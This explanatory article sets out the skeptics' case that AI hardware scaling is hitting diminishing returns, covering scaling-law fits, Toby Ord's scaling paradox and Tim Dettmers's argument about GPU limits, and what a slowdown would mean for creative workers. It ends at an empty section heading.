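# Will Hardware Scaling Hit Diminishing Returns? The Skeptics' Case and What It Means for Creative Work

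## What hardware scaling is and what the skeptics claim

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Since about 2020, the companies behind them have improved each generation in large part by using far more computation to train it than they used for the one before. Hardware scaling means increasing the computation used in training through more chips, better chips or longer runs. Scaling skeptics expect this to bring smaller and smaller improvements or to become impossible to sustain, and many of them conclude that AI progress will slow.

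### How a language model learns

Training starts with a neural network, which is in effect an enormous formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the developer feeds the network a vast amount of text and code, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and has it predict each token from those before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that this simple process produces.

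Researchers measure success by the loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and the developer looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so it is about 0.7 if the probability was 50 per cent and about 3 if it was 5 per cent. The average over a long text is the model's loss on that text, also called log-perplexity.

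Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant. Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts tasks and the developer rewards success, for instance when a program the model has written passes its tests. According to Raschka, pretraining supplies knowledge, later training gives the model access to that knowledge, and the software around the model lets the model apply it.

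Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. Ten thousand chips, each doing 400 trillion operations a second for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model, so a model that writes three pages of reasoning before answering a geometry question uses much more of it than one that answers at once. Effective compute adjusts training compute for better methods and data. If a new technique reaches the same performance with half the computation, a training run of 10^26 FLOP that uses it counts as 2 × 10^26.

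*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay based on experience of training models, compares a model to a telescope to explain why more computation makes a better predictor. A larger model is like a wider aperture, and more training data is like a longer exposure. Both reveal finer detail, and both use more compute. Early in training, the model learns patterns that occur everywhere, such as common word pairs. With more capacity and data, it learns rarer or more complex patterns, some of which people recognize as skill in mathematics or programming.

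The essay admits that much of this is practitioners' intuition and attaches conditions to it. More compute helps only if the training objective, the data, the network's design, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters and the engineering of the computer cluster are all good enough not to hold the model back. Several of the skeptics' arguments are that one of these conditions is about to fail, most often the supply of data.

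### Where the growth in compute comes from

In the ten-thousand-chip example above, training compute is the number of chips times the speed of each times the length of the run. A developer can increase any of the three. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI*, a page last updated in November 2026, that the training compute of frontier language models (the largest of their time) has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90 per cent interval is four to six times a year. Over the whole period, training compute has grown by a factor of roughly 10,000.

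In an older analysis of models from 2018 on, Epoch AI split the growth in training compute into three parts. Each year, the number of chips in a training run grew 1.69-fold, the length of runs 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40 per cent of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for a little over a quarter. The three figures multiply to less than the 4.2-fold total in the same analysis because Epoch AI lacked some of the data for many models. The breakdown leaves out utilization, the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a real workload achieves, which rose only about 1.1-fold a year in the 22 models with usable figures.

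Better chips have been the smallest of the three sources of growth. Most of it came from companies buying more chips and running them for longer. A slowdown in chip design would therefore slow the growth but not stop it by itself, whereas a shortage of money or electricity would directly affect the largest source.

### From the bitter lesson to the large training runs

The argument for this strategy predates most of the models it produced. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from self-play.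 In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton called the lesson bitter because the researchers' own expertise helped at first but later held back progress.

Sutton attributed the pattern to the exponentially falling cost of computation, which means that methods that can use more computation eventually overtake methods that can't. He did not claim that each extra unit of computation helps as much as the last, and his argument would weaken if the cost stopped falling. He named two methods that scale, learning and search, so his argument covers more than bigger training runs. A model that tries many lines of reasoning before it answers is closer to search.

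The industry began pursuing the idea seriously after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. By then researchers had found scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate loss to model size, data and training compute. Wolfe explains in *Scaling Laws for LLMs* that these formulas let developers predict the result of a larger, more expensive training run before paying for it, which gave companies the confidence to keep investing.

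Training runs grew accordingly. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counted more than 30 such models by June 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, was the first to pass 10^26. Its successor, Grok 4, is the largest known run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings, at about 5 × 10^26. These are outside estimates because developers seldom publish the number, and even the records Epoch AI labels "confident" may be off by a factor of three, but the upward trend is clear. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single site could by then repeat GPT-4's training more than twenty times a month.

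The meaning of "scaling" has changed over time. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* recounts that companies first applied the word to the number of parameters, then to compute, to the amount and quality of data, and finally to reinforcement learning and the length of a model's reasoning. Clear scaling laws exist only for model size, a fixed kind of pretraining data and the loss on that data. The shifting meaning causes much confusion, because people who disagree about whether scaling is dead may be talking about different things, such as pretraining and reasoning time.

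### Three separate claims

Skeptics' arguments often run together three claims that need different evidence:

1. Falling returns: each additional unit of compute improves the model by less than the unit before it.
2. Slowing supply: the compute available for training will grow more slowly than it has until now.
3. Slowing progress: models will therefore improve more slowly.

Few people dispute that returns are falling, because the scaling laws that developers use to plan training runs have that shape. Falling returns don't necessarily mean slowing progress, though. Suppose that a model's score on some test rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute. Going from 1 unit of compute to 10 takes 9 extra units, and going from 10 to 100 takes 90. Both steps add 10 points, so each extra unit in the second step adds a tenth as much as in the first. But if compute grows fivefold a year,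 it increases tenfold every 17 months, and the score rises by a steady 7 points a year for as long as that growth lasts.

If the growth of compute drops to 2.5 times a year, the score rises by 4 points a year instead of 7, even though the returns to compute haven't changed. The yearly gain returns to 7 points if better methods also double the value of each FLOP every year, because effective compute then grows fivefold again. Progress therefore slows only if returns are falling, the supply of compute is growing more slowly, and algorithmic progress (improvements in methods or data that reach the same performance with less compute) doesn't make up the difference.

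Real measurements look something like the first half of this example. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has risen in a straight line since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI, while training compute multiplied. This supports the example only loosely. The size of a point depends on how Epoch AI combines the tests, and nobody knows whether equal gains on the index are equal gains in usefulness. Developers were also adding reinforcement learning and inference compute in those years, so the trend does not isolate the effect of larger pretraining runs.

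The claim that supply will slow is a forecast about factories, power stations and budgets, and there is already some evidence for it. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. Training compute can grow faster than that for a while, because the leading developers do not yet hold most of the world's AI chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of global AI compute in 2025, and growing revenue and investment have let OpenAI and Anthropic expand faster than the world total. But there are limits to how far developers can increase their share of compute or lengthen their training runs. Training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make poor economic sense, and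 expects developers to reach that limit around 2027 (with a range from 2025 to 2029). They could respond by adding chips faster, but that would cost more. A slowdown in supply is therefore plausible for the late 2020s, even though training compute has so far kept growing fivefold a year.

### Why creative workers have a stake in it

Creative labour is paid work in writing, translation, illustration, design, music, performance and screen production. A model competes with it when a client finds the output good enough for the price. Where that has already happened, as with product descriptions and user manuals, a slowdown changes little because existing models will not get worse. The dispute matters for work that models do not yet do well enough, such as novels and literary translation. If progress slows, people keep that work for longer and have more time to bargain, retrain or press for new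 laws. If it does not slow, a translator planning the next ten years has to assume much stronger competition well before the decade ends.

Evidence from the general dispute about scaling is harder to apply to creative work. The loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 come from predicting computer code, and developers have been steering their training data towards code, mathematics and science. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* points out that a difficult mathematics text is often easier for a good model to predict than a personal blog, whose author makes odd word choices and wanders off on tangents. Prose with a distinctive voice is more like the blog, so a falling loss on code is weak evidence that models are getting closer to writing as well as a novelist.

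### The positions

Some researchers hold that scaling is near its limits. In November 2026 Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which convenes a panel of experts every five years, published a report by twelve of them under Michael Wooldridge of Oxford. According to Constantin's summary, *Stanford AI100 report* (2026), the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but finds that supply is now a problem, with new, high-quality data running short and compute for frontier models costing too much. The panel expects the next phase to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason, so the report is not a forecast that AI will stop improving.

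Others think scaling still brings worthwhile gains. Pachocki treats falling loss as the key to understanding AI's advance, and he released measurements for models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, as well as an unreleased model. Raschka reads these measurements as confirmation that pretraining is not levelling off and has just become too dull to attract attention. He expects the large developers to keep investing in it.

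A third group doubts that progress still depends mainly on hardware. Small models now outperform huge ones from a few years ago, which *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* attributes largely to better data. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Some suspect that it lacked the other companies' improvements in method. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much models improve without better base models, using models whose parameters anyone can download. Among those with equally good base models, capability still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (the 95 per cent interval is 35 to 75 per cent). Ivanov is unsure whether this applies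 to the closed models of the leading companies. The result also does not show that half of progress is independent of hardware, because reinforcement learning and long reasoning require chips too.

The second and third groups can disagree about why the same loss curve is falling. OpenAI plotted its loss against the date, and Raschka, though enthusiastic, would still like to see it plotted against training FLOP. Until OpenAI publishes that plot, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better data and methods.

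## The argument from the scaling curves

In 2020, OpenAI's researchers plotted loss against training compute for models much smaller than today's. The skeptics' mathematical case starts from that plot and from formulas other researchers have fitted since. Dario Amodei, who worked on the 2020 curves and now runs Anthropic, took them as a reason to build far larger models. Skeptics use the same curves to show how much each further improvement would cost.

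### A million times more compute to halve the loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that if a developer has enough data and picks the best model size for each compute budget, the loss L depends on training compute C as follows:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

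The constant C₀ is about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, but its exact value depends on details such as how the developer splits text into tokens. This relation is a power law, meaning that one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. The exponent, 0.050, sets how quickly the loss falls.

If a developer multiplies compute by a factor k, the new loss is k^-0.05 times the old one. To halve the loss, k^-0.05 must equal 1/2, so k = 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or 1,048,576, which means compute has to double twenty times. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 11 per cent. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, halving the loss takes about eight and a half years.

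The formula can't hold forever, because it lets the loss fall to zero, and text is not fully predictable. Even a perfect model cannot predict with certainty whether a person who writes "I really like" will name chocolate or cheese next. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their data but wrote that the trend must flatten eventually.

### The Chinchilla formula

Two years later a team at DeepMind added the missing floor. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula to the results:

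L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have. The middle term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the last term is the loss added by its limited training data. Together, those two terms make up the reducible loss.

Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed budget can have a bigger model or more data, but not both. The best split is the one that minimizes L while holding 6ND constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives a model size that grows as C^0.45 and a dataset that grows as C^0.55. Put those back into the formula and both penalties shrink at the same rate, so the whole reducible loss does too:

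L − 1.69 is proportional to C^-0.1535

The exponent comes from (0.34 × 0.28) / (0.34 + 0.28). Halving the reducible loss therefore takes 2^(1/0.1535), or about 91 times more compute.

That is far less than a million times more compute, but it halves only the reducible part of the loss, which is much smaller than the total. The team tested its advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94, so seven-eighths of the loss is already irreducible. Using 91 times more compute would lower the total to about 1.81, a fall of 6 per cent, whereas the 2020 formula gives a fall of 20 per cent for the same increase. At Chinchilla's scale, the newer formula therefore predicts a smaller improvement in total loss, and it implies that no amount of compute could halve that total.

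### Why the answers differ so much

Most of the gap between 91 and a million comes from whether the fitted curve includes a floor. At 10^20 FLOP, a typical size for these experiments, the Chinchilla formula puts the reducible loss at 0.91 out of a total of 2.60, or about a third. If the reducible part falls with an exponent of 0.15, the total falls with an exponent of about 0.05, which is what the 2020 team measured. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, surveyed the literature and found that nearly every study that fits a plain power law, with no floor, gets an exponent near 0.05, including GPT-3's. For GPT-4, they read the points off OpenAI's published chart and got an exponent of 0.067 without a floor and 0.120 with one.

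The Chinchilla constants also contained a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours of dots in one of the paper's charts and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The same derivation now gives an exponent of 0.178, so halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times more compute. One cause of the discrepancy was that 0.2849 had been rounded to 0.28, but restoring the lost digits only lowers the original answer from 91 to 88. The larger cause was that the DeepMind team's fitting program stopped before it had found the best values, which a lead author later confirmed. Besiroglu and colleagues had become suspicious because the published error margins were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The original constants also implied about 70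 training tokens per parameter, whereas the new fit agrees with the 20 that the team had used for Chinchilla itself.

A modest change in the exponent nearly halves the compute required, because the exponent sits in the denominator of another exponent. But the new fit also raises the floor on loss, which leaves less to gain from scaling.

| Fit | Irreducible loss | Exponent on compute | Compute needed for a halving | Resulting fall in Chinchilla's total loss |
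|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | none | 0.050 | 1,000,000 times (total loss) | 50% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.154 | 91 times (reducible loss) | 6% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.178 | 49 times (reducible loss) | 4% |

Researchers have to estimate the floor from the fit, which is hard to do accurately when the models are still well above it. Ferbach and colleagues fitted one set of training runs repeatedly while allowing the floor to rise from almost zero to about 1.05, and the exponent rose from 0.048 to 0.074. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports a nearly twofold change in the exponent for another family of models when the fit leaves out the floor. Ferbach's team also fitted the sum of two power laws, one steep and one shallow. This matched their data better than a single power law and put the floor at about 0.11 instead of 1.04, with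 a long-run exponent of only 0.03. The two curves are nearly identical over the measured range, but the single power law implies that progress on the loss will end fairly soon, while the sum implies that it will continue for a very long time and be extremely expensive.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) finds that the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling curves have similar slopes between roughly 10^19 and 10^22 FLOP and diverge on either side. Frontier models are far above that range. Grok 4, for example, used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 50,000 times the top of it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on runs larger than those used to fit it and found that its errors grew as the difference in size increased. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) traces disagreements between published scaling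 laws to choices such as the equation, the training setup and the fitting method.

Extrapolation can still work when a company uses its own methods and data. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Each further cut in loss almost certainly takes several times more compute than the last. It is much less certain whether the multiple is 49 or 91, and where the cuts end.

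### Toby Ord's scaling paradox

In the essay *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses these curves to make a more general argument. The paradox is that scaling has clearly worked even though its returns are terrible by the usual standards of computer science.

Part of Ord's explanation is how people draw the charts. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it showed the model's accuracy on a hard high-school mathematics contest rising in a straight line as compute increased. But the compute axis was logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplied compute by the same factor. A straight line on such a chart means that steady gains in accuracy need exponentially growing resources, which is typical of brute-force methods that try every possibility. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a 2026 discussion of Ord's essays, warns in its summary of a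 later essay that this type of chart "can be highly misleading".

The famous 2020 charts are logarithmic on both axes. The plotting software also stretched them so that each line ran from corner to corner, which meant readers could learn nothing from how steep it looked. The horizontal axis covered many factors of ten, and the vertical axis covered about half of one. Ord redrew the compute chart on ordinary axes, defining accuracy as one divided by the loss. By that measure, compute has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy, so the line is almost vertical. The power is 11 for data and 13 for parameters. Problems that computer scientists consider tractable rarely involve powers above 3.

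The 20 is the reciprocal of the 2020 exponent, so it also comes from a formula with no floor. Ord adds that the Chinchilla curve is worse than a power law because it bends even when both axes are logarithmic. That is true of the total loss, but any curve with a floor bends on such a chart, even if the reducible part follows a perfect power law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* warns against fitting straight lines for this reason. The bend therefore doesn't by itself show that models are learning less from each increase in compute than they used to.

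Ord's most concrete evidence is the GPT series. GPT-2 took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, GPT-3 about 3 × 10^23 and GPT-4 about 2 × 10^25, which is roughly 70 times more at each step. Ord remarks that in most areas of life, people who put in 70 times the resources would expect to notice a difference. The Chinchilla exponent implies that multiplying compute by 70 cuts the reducible loss by 48 per cent, so each GPT generation corresponds to about one halving. The match is rough because OpenAI did not train the earlier models the way the Chinchilla team recommends. People who used these models noticed each halving, even though the total loss fell by a much smaller percentage.

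### Whether better methods change the curve

Developers also improve their algorithms. Ord used Epoch AI's estimate at the time that these improvements cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. Training compute was growing fourfold a year, so effective compute grew about twelvefold. Ord replies that better algorithms change only the constant in the formula. If a new method makes each FLOP worth three, the loss becomes proportional to (3C)^-0.05 instead of C^-0.05. The curve shifts but keeps its slope, so halving the loss again still takes a million times as much compute.

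Experiments with optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training, mostly support this. Ferbach and colleagues designed one that reached the same loss as the standard method with up to 40 per cent better compute efficiency. They also compared five optimizers and found that the exponents that govern large runs were almost identical, at 0.029 to 0.030. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the exponents are fixed and only the coefficients are left to explain.

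Other improvements also change the curve's slope. The 2020 team advised developers to put most of any extra compute into bigger models, whereas the Chinchilla team advised splitting it about equally between size and data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calculates that the saving from switching to the newer advice depends on the size of the run, and that above roughly 10^23 FLOP it follows its own power law, which changes the slope. Ferbach's survey describes another case, in which a better way of setting up a network before training raised the exponent from 0.051 to 0.056. That reduces the increase in compute needed to halve the loss from about 800,000-fold to about 240,000-fold.

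Whether developers can change the exponent depends on why the loss follows a power law. One theory, which *Neural Scaling Universality* describes as a rival to its own, attributes the power law to the data. Models learn common patterns first, and each rarer pattern lowers the average loss by less because it comes up less often. If the frequencies of the patterns follow a power law, the loss will too. Developers could then change the exponent by changing the mix of their training data. If the exponent is fixed, Ord is right about nearly everything, except that developers can occasionally gain by correcting a bad recipe.

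Even then, a constant that improves threefold every year matters a great deal for predicting when models will reach a given level. Ord accepts this, and sums up progress as impressive as a function of time but not as a function of resources.

Ord makes a larger concession, that loss is a technical measure and the formulas don't predict how much a customer will pay for a lower one. Early believers in scaling saw that a large company could still afford a training run thousands of times bigger than any before it, and that the result could, at best, be a system able to do more than half of all human work. If revenue from each generation of models covers the cost of training the next, scaling can continue until electricity, chips or data run out. Financial returns might even grow faster than spending, which would help explain why a few companies invest as much as they can.

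Translation shows how that could happen. A publisher has little use for a machine translation of a novel if an editor must rewrite every page, but may stop hiring a translator if the editor has to correct only one page in twenty. The improvement between those two points could be small on any technical scale and still eliminate the translator's whole fee. The market for translators could therefore change quickly even if a model's loss falls slowly.

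### Test scores that cannot rise above 100 per cent

Loss means little to most people, so some skeptics plot the curve with test scores instead. An older set of projections, by Andrew Lohn for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared spending on computing with the share of AI-generated programs that pass their tests. Increasing the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million raised the pass rate from about 65 to about 75 per cent. A billion dollars would apparently bring it to 80 per cent, and a trillion dollars only to 90.

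These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Record pass rates had already overtaken them when CSET published the report, because users had found better ways to apply existing models. The report also described signs that growth in training compute was slowing, but the fivefold yearly growth has so far continued. Lohn anticipated part of Ord's concession, noting that small performance gains might be enough to enable valuable or dangerous abilities.

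The projected gains shrink quickly in percentage points because fewer failures remain to remove. The first tenfold increase in budget cuts the failure rate from 35 per cent to 25, the second cuts it to 20, and the last three together cut it to 10. As a share of the remaining failures, the reduction is 29 per cent for the first increase, 20 per cent for the second, and about 21 per cent on average for each of the last three, so the rate of improvement hardly changes after the first step. Even so, going from 20 per cent failures to 10 takes a thousand times the budget.

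Hemant Shukla, who set up a computing centre for graphics chips at Berkeley Lab, ran into the same problem in a December 2025 essay, *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*. The essay uses MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and draws an S-shaped curve through the scores of two models, Llama 3 70B at about 10^24 FLOP and Claude 4.1 at about 10^25. On this curve, a model scores 90 per cent at 10^25 FLOP and 95 per cent at 5.6 × 10^25. Multiplying compute by ten adds about 12 points at 10^25 FLOP, 3 points at 10^26 and less than 1 point beyond 10^27. Shukla calls this a wall. Using a score of 90 per cent as a stand-in for artificial general intelligence, Shukla concludes that scale alone no longer leads to it.

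Going from 90 to 95 per cent means making half as many mistakes, and on Shukla's curve that takes only 5.6 times more compute. If a model's mistakes kept halving with every 5.6-fold increase, its scores would run 90, 95, 97.5, 98.75, and each step would add half as many points as the one before, even though each step halves the mistakes. The gain from a tenfold increase in compute would then shrink by a factor of 2.5 each time. Shukla reports a factor of 3.6, so on a logarithmic scale the 100 per cent limit alone accounts for roughly 70 per cent of the flattening.

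The remaining 30 per cent comes from the curve levelling off slightly below a perfect score. Shukla puts that level near 95 per cent, although the gains quoted in the essay imply about 98. The evidence for a plateau at either level is thin, because an S-shaped curve flattens whatever the data look like, and two points cannot show where. If models do stall at 95 per cent, the reason might be that some questions have wrong or disputed answers, which would be a fault of the test.

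Shukla also mistakenly takes 0.34 from the Chinchilla formula as the exponent for compute, when it is the exponent for the number of parameters. The exponent for compute is about 0.15, far below the essay's uncertainty band of 0.26 to 0.42. The two models also come from different companies, with different data and later training, so the distance between them does not isolate the effect of compute.

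Any test with a maximum score separates models well in the middle of its range and badly near the top, and models reach the top because they have improved. A flat line near the top might mean that progress has stopped or that the test has become too easy. Counting mistakes instead of correct answers helps for a while. Eventually researchers need harder questions or a measure with no upper limit, such as the length of the tasks a model can finish.

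### From loss to useful ability

The curves support the claim that returns are falling, which few people dispute. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a short blog note, argues that people really use the phrase to mean results worse than the known power laws predict. The formulas above are those power laws, so they are not evidence that results fall short of them.

The scaling curves also don't measure what a model can do. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier and much larger model, which makes for an unusually clean comparison. Chinchilla's loss on a standard collection of Wikipedia articles was about 4 per cent lower. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that its larger training set could have included some of the test text, so the true difference may have been even smaller. Yet on MMLU, an exam-style test of 57 subjects and the forerunner of MMLU-Pro, Chinchilla scored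 67.6 per cent against Gopher's 60.0, which is 19 per cent fewer mistakes. On BIG-bench, a varied set of tasks, it scored 65.1 per cent against 54.4. So a fall in loss that looks negligible on Ord's redrawn chart came with an improvement that users would notice.

But the gains were uneven. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four of the 62 BIG-bench tasks, including recognizing dark humour. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, caution against using the curves to forecast performance on particular tasks. Performance can exceed what the curves suggest, too. In experiments cited in a discussion of *A quick note on AI scaling asymptotes*, researchers retrained generative models as classifiers, which kept improving even as the original models' loss approached its floor. Small gains in accuracy can also compound when a task has many steps.

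Loss is a poor guide to ability partly because it is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy or unimportant. Suppose a model writing a novel has an average loss of 1.94, and 2 per cent of the tokens depend on remembering something from an earlier chapter, such as which sister has the letter. The model gives the right token a probability of 10 per cent in those cases. A better model raises that to 80 per cent but is otherwise the same. Its average loss is only 0.04 lower, or about 2 per cent, yet it usually gets these details right where the first model usually got them wrong. Slightly better guesses about punctuation could reduce the loss by the same amount, and the loss curve would look the same.

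## The argument that chips are reaching physical limits

A scaling curve shows how much compute an improvement takes, but not how much that compute costs. For years, chips improved quickly enough to offset part of the cost of using more compute. In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Tim Dettmers, who researches efficient AI at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argues that this has ended and that "GPUs will no longer improve meaningfully". GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips that train most large models. Dettmers accepts that scaling improves models, as the scaling laws describe, but expects only one or two more years of scaling before further improvements become physically infeasible.

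### Why moving data costs more than calculating

A GPU multiplies and adds numbers and moves them between its memory and its arithmetic circuits. A multiplication happens in one small spot, so the resources it takes hardly depend on the size of the rest of the chip. Moving a number takes more resources the farther it has to go, and according to Dettmers, the amount rises with the square of the distance.

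Distance also makes large memories slow. Bits take up space, so a flat memory that holds four times as much is about twice as wide. Signals travel roughly twice as far, and by Dettmers's rule moving the data takes four times the resources. Processors therefore keep the data they use most in the L1 cache, a tiny, fast memory beside the arithmetic circuits. The L2 and L3 caches hold more but are slower. All three use the same technology and differ mainly in size and distance from the arithmetic circuits.

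Shrinking transistors helps arithmetic more than it helps moving data. A multiplying circuit shrinks with its transistors, but the model's parameters still have to travel to it from memory. Designers have responded by giving more of each chip to memory, and the arithmetic circuits now take up only a trivial share of the area. Dettmers thinks a manufacturer could easily build a chip that performs 10^19 operations a second, but its memory could not supply numbers fast enough to use that speed.

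Suppose a chip can fetch 40 trillion numbers a second from its main memory and do 12,000 trillion multiplications a second. To use all its arithmetic capacity, it has to use each number it fetches 300 times. If the program uses each number only 100 times, the chip does 4,000 trillion multiplications a second and two-thirds of its capacity sits idle. Doubling the number of arithmetic circuits would not make the program run faster, because the speed of the memory sets the limit.

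The blogger jianyuh (2026), in *token economics*, puts the real ratio near 300 for almost every recent data-centre GPU. When a model writes for a single user, the chip fetches each parameter it needs, uses it once and has to fetch it again for the next token, so almost all the arithmetic circuits sit idle. Companies get around this by serving hundreds of users at once, using each fetched parameter for all of them. In pretraining, a chip processes thousands of tokens together and reuses each parameter far more. Dettmers's point about memory therefore applies more strongly to running models than to training them, although moving data is also a problem in training, because thousands of chips have to exchange their results.

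In her 2023 essay *The Transistor Cliff*, Sarah Constantin found that over 20 years arithmetic had become 90,000 times faster, while the bandwidth of ordinary memory (the rate at which it delivers data) had grown only 30-fold. In her most pessimistic scenario, this memory bottleneck would limit the growth of training compute to 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. Training compute actually grew about 25-fold from GPT-4 in 2023 to Grok 4 in 2025. Constantin had also listed ways around the limit, including memory chips stacked in layers and FlashAttention, a method that makes a model read from memory less often. The bottleneck was real, but it was a poor basis for a forecast because engineers kept finding ways to relieve it.

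### Gains that work only once

For decades, chips improved mainly because transistors became smaller and cheaper. According to figures Constantin cites, the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and has since risen. Transistors kept shrinking, but she expected them to reach two physical limits by about 2030. Below a certain size, heat can randomly switch a transistor on or off, and the light manufacturers use to etch circuits cannot produce much finer lines.

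Dettmers argues that GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and that progress since then has come from features that each give one large gain and are then used up. Tensor cores are circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers in one operation, which lets the chip reuse each number it fetches. Once they handle nearly all of a model's multiplications, there is little work left to move to them. Another circuit fetches the next block of data while the chip is still working on the current one. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks memory chips in layers right next to the processor, with many connections working in parallel.

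Lower precision has been the most productive of these features, and its limit is the easiest to see. Precision is the number of bits a chip uses for each number. Halving it halves the data the chip moves and allows smaller arithmetic circuits, so more of them fit in the same area. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, 8-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast as 16-bit, and 4-bit runs twice as fast as 8-bit. But a developer using 4 bits can halve the precision only twice more, because each number needs at least one bit.

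Accuracy usually fails before that. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values, 8 bits 256, 4 bits 16 and 2 bits only four. Designers make better use of the 16 values in a 4-bit format by giving each small block of numbers its own scaling factor. In earlier research, Dettmers worked out which formats and block sizes are best, and chipmakers have adopted the results. Dettmers expects any further change to be a trade-off. If a developer goes from 4 bits to 2 and needs twice as many parameters to restore the model's quality, the new model uses the same amount of memory but needs twice as many multiplications.

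Some items on the list can still produce gains. Training in 4 bits is recent, and many developers have yet to benefit from it. Experiments have matched the loss of 16-bit training by using 4 bits for most of the run and 16 bits at the end. HBM has also improved repeatedly, and the newest Nvidia chips use its sixth generation. Dettmers allows for more progress in HBM and in packaging several small chips together, but expects little from it.

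### What better chips have been worth to buyers

Dettmers's economic argument starts from the premise that steady progress requires exponentially more compute. While GPUs improved exponentially, each dollar bought exponentially more compute, so developers could make steady progress with roughly steady spending. If GPUs stop improving, developers will have to increase their spending exponentially to maintain that progress.

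Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent about $3.8 billion on the AI chips it tracks in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, both in 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold over that period, so buyers got about 40 times as much computing power for 16 times the money. At the 2023 level of performance per dollar, the same computing power would have cost about $150 billion.

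Better chips therefore saved buyers about $90 billion in one quarter. But on a logarithmic scale, they account for only one-fourth of the growth, and higher spending accounts for the rest. Dettmers is right about what happens when chips stop improving, but wrong to describe exponential spending as new.

### Whether price-performance peaked in 2018

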